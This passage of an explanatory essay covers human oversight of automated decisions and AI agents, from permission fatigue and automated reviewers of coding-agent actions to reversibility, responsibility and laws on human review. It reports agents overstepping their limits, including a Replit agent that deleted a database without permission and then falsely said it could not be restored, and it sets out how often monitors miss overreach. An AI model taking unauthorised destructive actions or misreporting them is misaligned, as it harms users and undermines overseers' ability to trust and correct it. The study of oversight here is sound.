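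*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, reports that people click through familiar requests because they are tired or facing deadlines. Software that treats repeated approval as a sign of trust and asks less often could therefore be relying on approvals given without much thought.

### Supervising without approving every action

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced users of Claude Code let it act without approval more often than new users do, but also interrupt it more often. New users ran about 20% of sessions with full automatic approval, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users interrupted about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is a stretch of work between a user's instructions. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching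 and stepping in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction.

However, people may interrupt an agent too late, and they can't review its actions unless those actions were recorded. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), only 20% of developers logged or audited their agents' actions.

The agent can also stop on its own. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Stopping to ask when uncertain is the right policy for a machine in the off-switch game, but the figures don't show whether Claude Code stopped at the right moments. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of its stops were to get approval for an action.

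### Replacing the person who clicks "yes"

Developers have responded to habitual approval mainly by having another model check the requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the system OpenAI built for its coding agent, Codex. Of 10,000 actions in an example from inside the company, 9,280 stayed within a restricted area where the agent needs no permission. The other 720 would otherwise have interrupted the user, but a separate reviewing agent approved 713 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, so only three cases reached a person.

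Anthropic made a similar system the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code in August 2026. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers. In an earlier evaluation on real work, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. An automated check with those error rates would be worth about 5.5 in the off-switch example, compared with 2.5 for the testers. If the system blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission.

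These are companies' tests of their own products, and the automated checks also make mistakes. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constant permission requests don't make people safer, but points out that Anthropic's system still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. In the earlier evaluation, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions. In those misses, it usually detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic still advises people to review an agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to systems in use.

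People can do better when they get fewer and clearer permission requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who approved or refused each action blocked slightly more of the 7 than an automated reviewer did. They had only 18 decisions to make, about everyday matters such as purchases and emails.

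A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The share of overreach they blocked was 20 percentage points lower than among people who decided case by case. A rule protects people from their own habits only if it settles the decision beforehand, but this group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed it. They then usually said yes, and had personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead.

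### Why irreversible actions should come first

A pause is worth most when nobody can correct the action afterwards, as in the choice between a drug and an amputation. Suppose that someone can undo a bad action in the off-switch example, so that the loss is 1 instead of 10. Acting first is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 1 = 5.6, and asking a reliable person first, which is worth 6, adds only 0.4. If nobody can undo the action, asking first adds 4. People also have to notice a mistake before they can undo it. If they notice only half of the bad actions, acting first is worth 3.8, so asking first adds 2.2 and is again worth considering.

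An early mistake can also limit what the agent or its user can do later. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that the harm from an irreversible action includes its effect on every later step. A user can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent that has deleted the only copy of a file has to do the rest of the task without it.

Irreversible actions are also rare enough for people to give each one proper attention. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million agent actions, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent that asked permission only for irreversible actions would make about eight requests in 1,000 actions, far fewer than the 50 after which the testers had almost stopped noticing danger.

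A pause is most useful when an instruction is vague and the action can't be undone. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old versions of a project's code), and the agent permanently deleted branches from the shared online copy. The user may have meant only the branches on their own computer, so asking first would have been well worth the delay.

An agent may not know whether an action can be reversed. In July 2025 a Replit coding agent deleted a database without permission while working for the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. It told Lemkin that the data couldn't be restored, but Replit recovered the data from saved checkpoints, according to IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026). Organisations can therefore reduce how often an agent needs to pause for permission by keeping backups, or by holding its changes in a temporary folder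 before they overwrite anything. Bank transfers and other actions that reach outside the organisation are harder to reverse.

*Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes sorting agents' actions in advance into five classes of reversibility and requiring a person's approval by default for the three least reversible. It also warns that reversibility can't replace judging how much harm an action could do. Nobody can unsend an email, but most emails are harmless. An hour-long failure of a hospital's computers could hurt patients even if engineers then restored everything. The case for requiring a pause is strongest when an action is both harmful if wrong and hard to undo, such as deleting the only copy of a company's records or publishing private data.

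The request should state what the action will affect and whether anyone can reverse it, since a user who sees only a line of code may be no better placed to decide than the person in Garber and colleagues' example. If the user doesn't answer, the agent should not act. Waiting would be wrong when the delay itself would cause permanent harm, as when a plane is about to hit the ground, but a deletion or a bank transfer can usually wait until someone has read the request.

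## Do responsibility and fairness require a human to decide?

Many people would want a human judge or benefits officer even if a machine made fewer mistakes, because they think somebody must answer for the decision or that the person affected deserves a hearing. According to *The right to human decision*, a 2026 paper, the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States have all endorsed a right to a human decision. It can mean a right to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, to opt out and have a person decide, or to keep machines out of certain decisions entirely.

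### Who answers for a machine's mistake?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in 2004. We normally blame people for harm only if they could have foreseen it and had some control over it. A machine that learns from experience may do things that its makers could not predict and its operators could not prevent, so blaming either seems unfair. Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons in 2007. Suppose an autonomous aircraft bombs surrendering soldiers. The programmers may have warned that it would sometimes choose wrongly, the commander did not pick the target, and punishing the machine would be meaningless. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is unethical, because a just war requires somebody who can fairly be held responsible for the deaths.

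The argument for having a human decide doesn't depend on error rates. A family that loses its benefits by mistake may want an explanation from someone who could have decided otherwise, and it is little comfort that the program makes fewer mistakes than the staff did.

A person can be responsible for a system's decisions without making each one. An official who buys a program, sets the threshold at which it acts and runs it on thousands of claims can foresee that it will make errors, though not which ones. Similarly, a drug company that sells a medicine can foresee that it will harm a few patients without knowing who they are. If everyone involved took reasonable care, there may be nobody to blame for an error. That is also true of some mistakes by careful doctors and judges, and the victim can still receive compensation.

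Putting a person in charge of each case can even protect those most responsible. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the system and its makers. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) gives the example of the destroyer USS John McCain, which collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors. The ship's new navigation system had been prone to errors, so the captain used it in manual mode, unaware that this removed safeguards and let one helmsman take over the steering from another without either noticing. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to fitting a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

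*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a false match by facial recognition software. The police chief blamed sloppy investigation, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. But the chief had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time, and he and its suppliers had far more say than the detective over whether the police used it.

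Crootof and colleagues suggest that it may be fair to hold a reviewer responsible if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Otherwise, responsibility belongs to whoever chose the system and the conditions of review.

### A hearing and the chance of mercy

Someone who faces prison or the loss of a home may want to explain themselves to another person even if it changes nothing. Denying them the chance can seem disrespectful, as if they were only data. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, so the flaws of human decision makers alone do not justify replacing them. A person can also show mercy, for example by reducing a deserved penalty for someone whose child is dying. A program could include a rule about dying children, but nobody can list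 every such circumstance in advance.

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, rejects these arguments as they apply to governments. He points out that criminal defendants mostly take part in their trials through lawyers, so the law seems to protect their choice of representative more than their wish to speak for themselves. A human decision is also not always more dignified. A welfare applicant may have to expose personal failings to a powerful stranger who judges them in minutes and may simply dislike them, and an impersonal program could spare them that. Mercy is a favour, so nobody can claim it as a right.

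The point about dignity is a good one, but it supports giving people a choice more than giving everyone a machine. Some applicants would feel humiliated by the stranger and others by the program. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which people saw decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved, although it mattered far more whether the data had been gathered for that decision or bought from elsewhere.

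Huq's reply about mercy is weaker. Prisoners have no right to a pardon, but abolishing pardons would still take something from them. However, mercy doesn't require a human to make the original decision. As Huq notes, an official can sometimes show mercy after a machine has decided, just as a governor can pardon someone without having conducted the trial.

### Which human?

People who ask for a human decision don't usually get to choose the human. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe a study in which 208 US federal judges proposed sentences for the same 16 imaginary defendants. The average sentence was seven years, and two judges picked at random differed by almost four years on average. If fairness means treating like cases alike, this is a serious failure even if the average sentence was right.

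Huq gives the example of federal sentencing in the US. In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled that the sentencing guidelines, a simple formula based on the crime and the offender's record, were no longer binding. Differences between judges' sentences then rose sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities also grew. The extra discretion let judges take each defendant's story into account, but it also made sentences depend more on which judge heard the case.

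A machine that gives the same answer every time removes this variation, but the choice of machine can be arbitrary too, as the two admissions models showed. Using only one of them would hide that arbitrariness without removing it. A consistent machine can also repeat the same bias in every case, whereas a person rejected by one prejudiced manager may find a fairer one elsewhere.

### Who holds public power?

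Officials exercise power on the public's behalf, and citizens can question them or vote out the politicians who appointed them. Relying on officials also limits how much power a government can use, because each decision takes somebody's time. If detaining a person or stopping their benefits took almost no staff time, a government might do it far more often. Huq accepts that a human role can restrain the state in this way, and suggests it might prevent rapid growth in the use of armed drones. He also accepts that human judgement leaves room for the law to develop. But he doubts that an individual right is the best way to control power, because scattered individuals rarely have the means to use such rights together.

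Requiring a human signature may preserve very little of this control. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada for an AI to draft rulings on contested unemployment benefits, reducing the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would review and sign each draft. If the referee disagreed and revised it, the department would investigate the discrepancy. The referee would keep the formal authority, but much of the real authority would pass to the AI because the referee would have so little time and every disagreement would lead to an investigation.

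The plan also shows how the debate has changed. Huq was writing about programs that make predictions, and thought machines were unsuited to decisions with an ethical element. Language models can now write a reasoned ruling, so the objection that machines can't give reasons is much weaker. This doesn't much weaken the argument about public power, because that argument is about who controls the decision and whether the public can remove them.

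### Huq's alternative, and the case for appeals

Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human decision. His standard covers more than calibrated probabilities. The machine must not rely on flawed training data, must meet the usual standards of performance, and should respect due process, privacy and equality. Governments would audit the whole system to find and correct its faults.

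Huq opposes even a narrow right of appeal to a human. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was denied housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her, and a conscientious official found the mistake. Huq argues against guaranteeing such a review to everyone in Taylor's position because people with money and education will be more likely to appeal, whether or not they are right. Some appellants will lie, and the reviewer will not always be able to tell. Correcting cases one at a time may also delay a better system that would help everyone.

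Suppose a machine refuses 1,000 housing applications, 50 of them wrongly, and 200 applicants appeal, including 25 who were wrongly refused. If the reviewer is right 80% of the time, the appeals correct 20 errors but create 35 new ones. Leaving aside the cost of the reviews, the appeals are still worthwhile if refusing an eligible family does more than 1.75 times as much harm as housing an ineligible one. Huq replies that a wrongly granted benefit may deprive another family in need, which would make the two errors about equally bad.

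The result depends heavily on what the reviewer has to judge. Taylor complained that the check had got a fact wrong, and officials can often settle such complaints with a document. If the reviewer is right 95% of the time, the same appeals correct about 24 errors and create about 9. Appeals also help auditors, as Huq concedes, because they can reveal a fault that affects many people. This is a good case for appeals about specific, checkable facts, but a much weaker one for asking a second person to reconsider everything.

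### What is the reviewer there to do?

Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a person may play in a machine's decision. One person can have several of them.

| Role | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | To fix errors and bias, or adapt the result to the circumstances | A doctor knows that a patient refuses blood transfusions |
| Resilience | To take over or stop the system when it fails | A pilot takes control from a faulty autopilot |
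| Justificatory | To give reasons for the decision | An official explains a refusal of parole |
| Dignitary | To show respect for the person affected | A judge passes sentence, even if a program predicts reoffending better |
| Accountability | To bear legal or moral responsibility | A doctor remains liable after taking a program's advice |
| Stand-in | To show that somebody has done something about the risks | A reviewer is there mainly so that the agency can tick a box |
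| Friction | To slow the system down | A trader must approve each high-speed trade |
| "Warm body" | To preserve a job | A driver stays in an automated truck |
| Interface | To help people use the system | A tax adviser enters a client's details |

Crootof and colleagues warn against adding a person without saying which of these roles the person will have, because each requires something different. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who gives reasons must understand how the machine reached its answer but needn't be able to change it. Someone who is there to take the blame only needs to be present. If a law doesn't specify the role, nobody can design the job well or check whether it works. Professions can also use the vagueness to defend their jobs, claiming to catch errors when they may be introducing them.

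They call a related mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers notice that a machine does something badly, add a person who should do it well, and expect to get the strengths of both. In Michigan, an automated system accused people of unemployment fraud, and a later audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong. When a person reviewed the accusations, 44% were wrong. The reviewers may well have prevented many false accusations, but adding a reviewer is not enough to fix a system with that error rate.

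### Green's case against oversight rules

Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals and official documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, a restriction that an agency can avoid by adding a token reviewer. Fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion. The other seven ask for "meaningful" oversight, which usually means that officials can disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, avoid relying on it too much and weigh all the relevant information.

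His first objection is that people can't reliably do these things, as the studies of overrides and automation bias suggest. His second is that the rules make bad algorithms look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court had doubts about the accuracy and fairness of COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. It still allowed judges to consider the scores in sentencing if they used their own discretion and saw a list of warnings. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory. If the score may not change any sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it may, the court's doubts about it still apply. He concludes that if the court was unwilling to allow COMPAS without human oversight, adding oversight gave it little reason to change its mind.

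He would still have an objection if the reviewers were better. He believes police facial recognition is unjust however accurate it is, and even perfect reviewers would make such a system harder to oppose.

Green's alternative puts the burden on the agency before it uses an algorithm. The agency must first publish a written case that the algorithm is appropriate at all. Some uses would be banned outright. For the rest, the answer depends on how much the decision needs individual discretion and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given the stakes:

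- If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can make most or all of the decisions.
- If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, only people should decide.
- In the mixed cases, people should decide unless rigorous research shows that the algorithm helps them.

If people are to oversee the algorithm, the agency must also show that they can do so effectively. Green suggests running experiments, first with members of the public and then with the professionals who will use the algorithm, and monitoring it once it is in use. Finally, the public or an elected body must approve the plan. His model for cities is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments need the city council to approve surveillance technology after a public report and a public meeting.

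### Does the alternative escape his own criticism?

Green's plan avoids part of this problem. The people who approve a system under the plan can reject it, unlike a detective or caseworker who must use whatever the agency has bought. They can also spend months on one decision, while a reviewer has minutes for each of thousands. After a failure, agency leaders would find it harder to blame junior staff, because the leaders would have signed the justification for using the system.

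Green criticises governments for relying on human oversight without evidence that it works, but he offers no evidence that councils or public consultations can judge algorithms well. He admits that achieving robust public participation is an open problem. A councillor who reads a technical evaluation may be as poorly equipped to challenge it as a caseworker is to challenge a score. Approval could also give a bad system more legitimacy than a reviewer would, since the agency could then say the public's representatives had accepted it. To meet Green's standard, governments would have to test the approval process, perhaps by submitting some plans with known flaws and counting how many are approved.

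The plan also requires an agency to prove that an algorithm is good enough, but lets it keep its existing staff without proving that they are. In the bail study, this rule would have protected the judges, most of whom did worse than a simple scoring system. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, finds it puzzling that lawmakers insist on a human most strongly where the stakes are highest, despite significant evidence that automation works well in fields such as health care and transport. A fairer version of Green's test would require the agency to publish the error rates and inconsistencies of its current decisions alongside those of the proposed system.

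### Time and room to object

Most of this debate is about the official, but the person affected may care less about who makes the decision than about whether they can do anything about it. Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that sound professional judgement is not enough if the person subject to it has no room to understand, question and reshape the decision. Ji mainly discusses how AI steers people's own choices, such as a career, but some of the proposed remedies also suit official decisions. They include lasting records of the assumptions behind a recommendation, opportunities to revisit it, and second chances when it turns out badly. Ji thinks these matter most for disadvantaged people, because losing time or money to a mistake harms them most.

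*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes a practical test of whether the person affected can see how to challenge a decision, get a prompt and impartial reconsideration, and receive an explanation and remedy that make sense. A bare refusal fails this test. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes software that can show rejected job applicants that they would have advanced if factors linked to, say, race or sex had not lowered their score by a certain number of points. It can also send a suspicious rejection to a human reviewer before it becomes final.

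Organisations often resist challenges to their algorithms. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, studied 43 disputes, including the protests that forced the withdrawal of the British exam-grading algorithm. Organisations denied responsibility or harm, defended their algorithms, avoided scrutiny, restricted people's ability to object, or made limited concessions and stalled. Many disputes were long, and successes were often partial or reversible. These were well-documented and mostly prominent cases, so someone with an ordinary complaint and no publicity may find it even harder to succeed.

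More time therefore helps the person only if the penalty is delayed too. Michigan's fraud system sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often didn't check, then began taking money from their wages and tax refunds if they didn't reply. A better default would have been to take nothing until the person had answered or an official had reached them. The state could have collected a genuine debt months later, whereas a family that misses its rent may lose its home. A defendant in jail before trial gains little from an appeal that takes months, so they must be able to object before the judge orders detention, or within a day or two afterwards.

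## What do current laws require?

Laws on automated decisions differ in how much human involvement they require. Some require a person to make the decision, while others require only that a person be able to overrule the machine. Many apply only after the machine has decided and someone asks for a review. Few let the person affected stop the decision from taking effect while a review is pending.

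### Decisions made solely by a machine

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in effect since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must allow the person to obtain human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

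The word "solely" leaves partly automated decisions outside the article. The EU's data protection authorities advised in 2018 that adding a token reviewer doesn't exempt a decision, because the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. But *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) points out that people may rubber-stamp a computer's advice, so partly automated decisions carry many of the same risks of discrimination as fully automated ones.

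The Court of Justice of the EU narrowed the gap in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring agency, computes the probability that a person will make their payments and supplies it to lenders. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. When she asked how SCHUFA had arrived at her score, it explained the method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied a number and that its customers made the decisions.

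The Court held that computing the probability is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the Court looked at who had real authority. If only the lender's refusal had counted as the decision, the woman might have been unable to get an explanation from anyone, because the lender didn't know how the score worked and SCHUFA would not have had to tell her.

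Under the judgment, the legal status of a credit agency's score depends on how lenders use it. If loan officers reject 99 of every 100 applicants with a low score, the agency has probably made the decision. If they also look at payslips and savings and lend to 40 of the 100, the agency probably hasn't made the decision, even though its software is the same. The Court set no percentage, and an agency may not know how closely lenders follow its scores.

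A second judgment, in February 2025, dealt with explanations. A phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated check rated her a poor credit risk. The Court said she was entitled to know, in terms she could understand, which of her data the check had used and how. It said a complex formula would not be enough, but that telling her how different data would have changed the result could be acceptable.

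### The pending change to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objects that the proposal moves the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The EU's member states, which negotiate through the Council, have been more cautious than the Commission. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, describes a compromise that keeps the prohibition but makes the contract exception easier to use.

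The disagreement is about when an automated decision is "necessary" for a contract. One could argue that it never is if a bank employs loan officers who could decide the application. A June draft from the Council of the EU (2026) rejects this argument and would let the bank use a machine even if a human could also decide. If several automated methods were equally effective, the bank would have to choose the least intrusive one. The customer would keep the right to human intervention, but the bank would no longer have to show that its staff couldn't have handled the case.

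The EU Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Talks on the final text can begin once the European Parliament adopts its own position, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that a June draft from two of the Parliament's committees largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions. For now, the 2018 version of Article 22 applies.

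### The power to overrule and stop the machine

The EU's AI Act of 2024 focuses on what a person overseeing the machine is able to do. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used to select job applicants, assess benefit claims and estimate creditworthiness. Article 14 requires the maker to design such a system so that the people overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate:

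- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must give the task to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

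These requirements mostly concern what overseers are able to do. An overseer who could override the machine but never does may satisfy Article 14, which sets no minimum time for reviewing a case. The article also requires awareness of automation bias, although training did not protect the doctors in Pakistan from it.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd by comparing it with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. As with missile sensors, much of the benefit of a second check depends on the two checks failing for different reasons. Suppose a system produces 1,000 false matches and one reviewer wrongly confirms 100 of them. If a second reviewer has the same error rate but makes unrelated errors, only 10 of those 100 would be confirmed twice. But if 50 of the 100 involve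 a resemblance that would fool anyone, the second reviewer would confirm all 50 of those and a few of the others.

EU or national law can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities from the two-person rule on the grounds that it is disproportionate. This exemption matters because a false match can do the most harm when police use the system, as the wrongful arrest in Detroit shows.

### When the AI Act's duties begin

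None of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and benefits, but in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They are now due to apply to those uses from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

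Older systems may be exempt for longer. Article 14 will apply to a hiring program first sold before December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. Employers could therefore keep using an unchanged program for years without the required controls. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if they are unchanged.

The same regulation weakened a duty already in force. Organisations previously had to take measures to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. They now have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding, a requirement that is easier to meet with a short course.

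### Decisions that a person must make

Several recent laws go further and require a person to make or confirm the decision. California's SB 947, signed on 30 September 2026 and effective from 1 July 2027, forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. According to the National Law Review, a human reviewer must evaluate the decision and corroborate it with other information, such as personnel records or peer reviews. The employer must tell the employee that a system played a role and, on request, describe the data about the employee that the system used.

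The law also bans using a system if the reviewer can't independently verify or corroborate its output, including its scores and predictions. This requires more than having someone look at the output. If a program reports that a worker missed 12 deliveries, a manager can check the delivery records. If it gives the worker a 70% chance of causing an accident next year, no record can confirm that figure for one person, and it is unclear what would count as corroboration. A reviewer whose job is to corroborate a dismissal may also look mainly for evidence that supports it, and most personnel files contain something unfavourable.

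Italy's Legislative Decree 179 of 7 October 2026 covers more decisions. Legal 500's *AI At Workplace* (2026) reports that, since 23 October, employers using AI have needed an effective and independent human decision to hire someone, change or end their employment, discipline them or assess their performance. Employees can't waive this protection, whereas under the GDPR a person can consent to an automated decision. A dismissal that breaks the rule is void, so employers have a strong reason to keep evidence of who decided and why.

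But the Italian rule excludes recruitment and candidate selection, even when a candidate is rejected. Under that rule, a program could reject 950 of 1,000 applicants and leave a person to choose among the remaining 50. Applicants therefore depend more on the GDPR, an older law that the employer must still follow. Its preamble gives recruitment without human intervention as an example of the decisions Article 22 covers.

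The EU's Platform Work Directive protects people who find work through apps, such as drivers and couriers. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Ponce Del Castillo (2026), in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards*, notes that workers can also have a human review decisions that an automated system only supported, so the directive avoids the problem of covering only "solely" automated decisions. Unusually, it also bars platforms from dismissing or disciplining the people who oversee these systems for doing their job, which includes overriding the system's decisions. Such a rule would be useful wherever managers penalise staff for departing from a program's estimate.

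Since July 2026, Arizona's HB 2175 has required a medical director to review each refusal individually before a health insurer can deny a claim or advance approval as not medically necessary. The director must use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. In *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, an article produced by the company CureIS Healthcare, Knight describes reviewers elsewhere approving a whole batch of recommendations while the system records a name and a time for each.

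Individual review is expensive at that scale. Knight puts the number of US payment claims at more than 5 billion a year. If insurers refused 1% of them as medically unnecessary and a doctor spent five minutes on each, the reviews would occupy about 2,300 doctors full time. Arizona's rule requires the reviewer to be independent but does not set how long a review should take, so an insurer could save money by cutting the five minutes to one.

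The rule also does not cover earlier steps, so it would not stop an insurer from setting targets like naviHealth's for the staff who handle a case before the doctor does.

### Why refusals need a person and approvals often don't

Arizona requires a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it, but lets a machine approve a claim without that review. Federal rules for Medicare Advantage similarly require a suitable health professional to review a request before the insurer refuses it as medically unnecessary. The laws on app workers and California employees cover suspensions and dismissals, but not bonuses or extra shifts.

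One reason for this asymmetry is that a wrong refusal usually does more harm than a wrong approval. A patient wrongly refused an operation may suffer permanent harm, while an insurer that wrongly pays for one loses some money. Insurers also gain from refusing claims, and a duty to involve a doctor works against that bias. Reviewing only refusals also saves a lot of work if most claims are sound.

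The rule also changes which claims are worth disputing for an insurer. Suppose a doctor's review costs $50 and a machine estimates a 10% chance that a $400 claim is unnecessary. Review could save at most $40 on average, so the insurer should pay the claim at once. At a 20% chance, review could save up to $80 on average and may be worthwhile. The break-even point is 12.5%. Without the rule, the insurer could refuse doubtful claims at almost no cost and wait to see who appealed.

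The asymmetry has drawbacks, though, because approvals can also do harm. A lender may approve a loan that the borrower can't repay, and a repeat prescription may continue a drug that has become dangerous. A clear mammogram is good news for most women, but a woman whose cancer was missed gets the same result. Lawmakers therefore need to ask whom an error would harm, which isn't always obvious from whether the person wanted the decision.

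Errors in approvals are also harder to find, because people appeal against refusals but rarely complain about a payment they should not have received. If a machine approves 10,000 claims and 300 of them are wrong, the insurer may not notice unless it checks some approvals. A random sample of 200 would contain about six of the errors, enough to reveal the problem.

Human review can even hurt the person it is meant to protect if the default is refusal. A patient who needs advance approval for an operation can't have it while the request waits for a doctor's review. An earlier California law, in force since 2025, addresses part of this problem by forbidding an insurer's AI to deny, delay or modify care on the grounds of medical necessity. The law treats delay like refusal, but a shortage of human reviewers can still delay care.

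### Rules that leave more to the machine

The United Kingdom, by contrast, loosened its restrictions when the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22. Under the new rules, in force since February 2026, an organisation no longer needs one of the three exceptions to let a machine make a significant decision, unless the decision uses sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. It still needs an ordinary legal basis for using the data, and it must tell people about such decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

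The practical difference may be small for a loan applicant. A bank in Paris can often rely on the contract exception, and applicants in both countries can ask for a human afterwards. The change matters more to organisations that have no contract with the people they assess. Under EU law, a credit-scoring agency like SCHUFA may find it hard to use the contract exception and can't easily ask millions of people for consent, an obstacle the UK Act removes.

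The Act also tries to define what counts as human involvement. A decision is solely automated if no human has a "meaningful" part in it. In judging this, an organisation must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. A loan decision could therefore count as solely automated if the loan officer merely copies a score, but the Act does not specify how much a person must do for their part to be meaningful.

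Germany permits full automation for a narrower set of decisions. Since 2017, public authorities have been able to fully automate a decision if a law allows it and the decision involves no discretion or room for judgement. A vehicle tax that depends only on a car's engine and emissions could qualify, but a hardship payment would not. Green's proposal would allow full automation in much the same cases.

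In January 2026, the US state of Utah announced a pilot that allows software from the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions for common long-term medicines without a doctor approving each one. The pilot excludes some drugs, including those with a high risk of abuse. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and the software refers doubtful cases to a doctor.

In the pilot, too, the software can approve a renewal by itself but refers a possible refusal to a person. Its safety depends on whether the software identifies the doubtful cases. The first 250 reviews are a useful test, but even if doctors found no errors in them, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.2%. For a drug class with 100,000 renewals a year, that would be up to about 1,200 errors, although many might do no harm. Checking a sample of later renewals would narrow the uncertainty and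 show whether the software had become less accurate.

### When the clinician has no time to check

Time matters more in the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) approach than in the European rules. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations to diagnose or treat a patient.

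FDA's guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026, recommends that makers meet this condition by describing in plain language which patients the software is for, what data it needs, how it reaches its recommendations and how well it performed in tests. The software should also give clinicians the relevant facts about the patient and point out any important missing data.

Software for time-critical decisions does not meet the condition, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. Hospitals can still use such software, but its maker must follow medical device rules, which often require giving FDA evidence that the software is safe and effective before selling it. The law therefore relies on clinicians to catch errors when they have time, and otherwise on checks of the software beforehand. An alarm that gives an hour or two's warning of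 sepsis would probably count as time-critical, while a program that suggests a cholesterol drug at a yearly check-up probably wouldn't.

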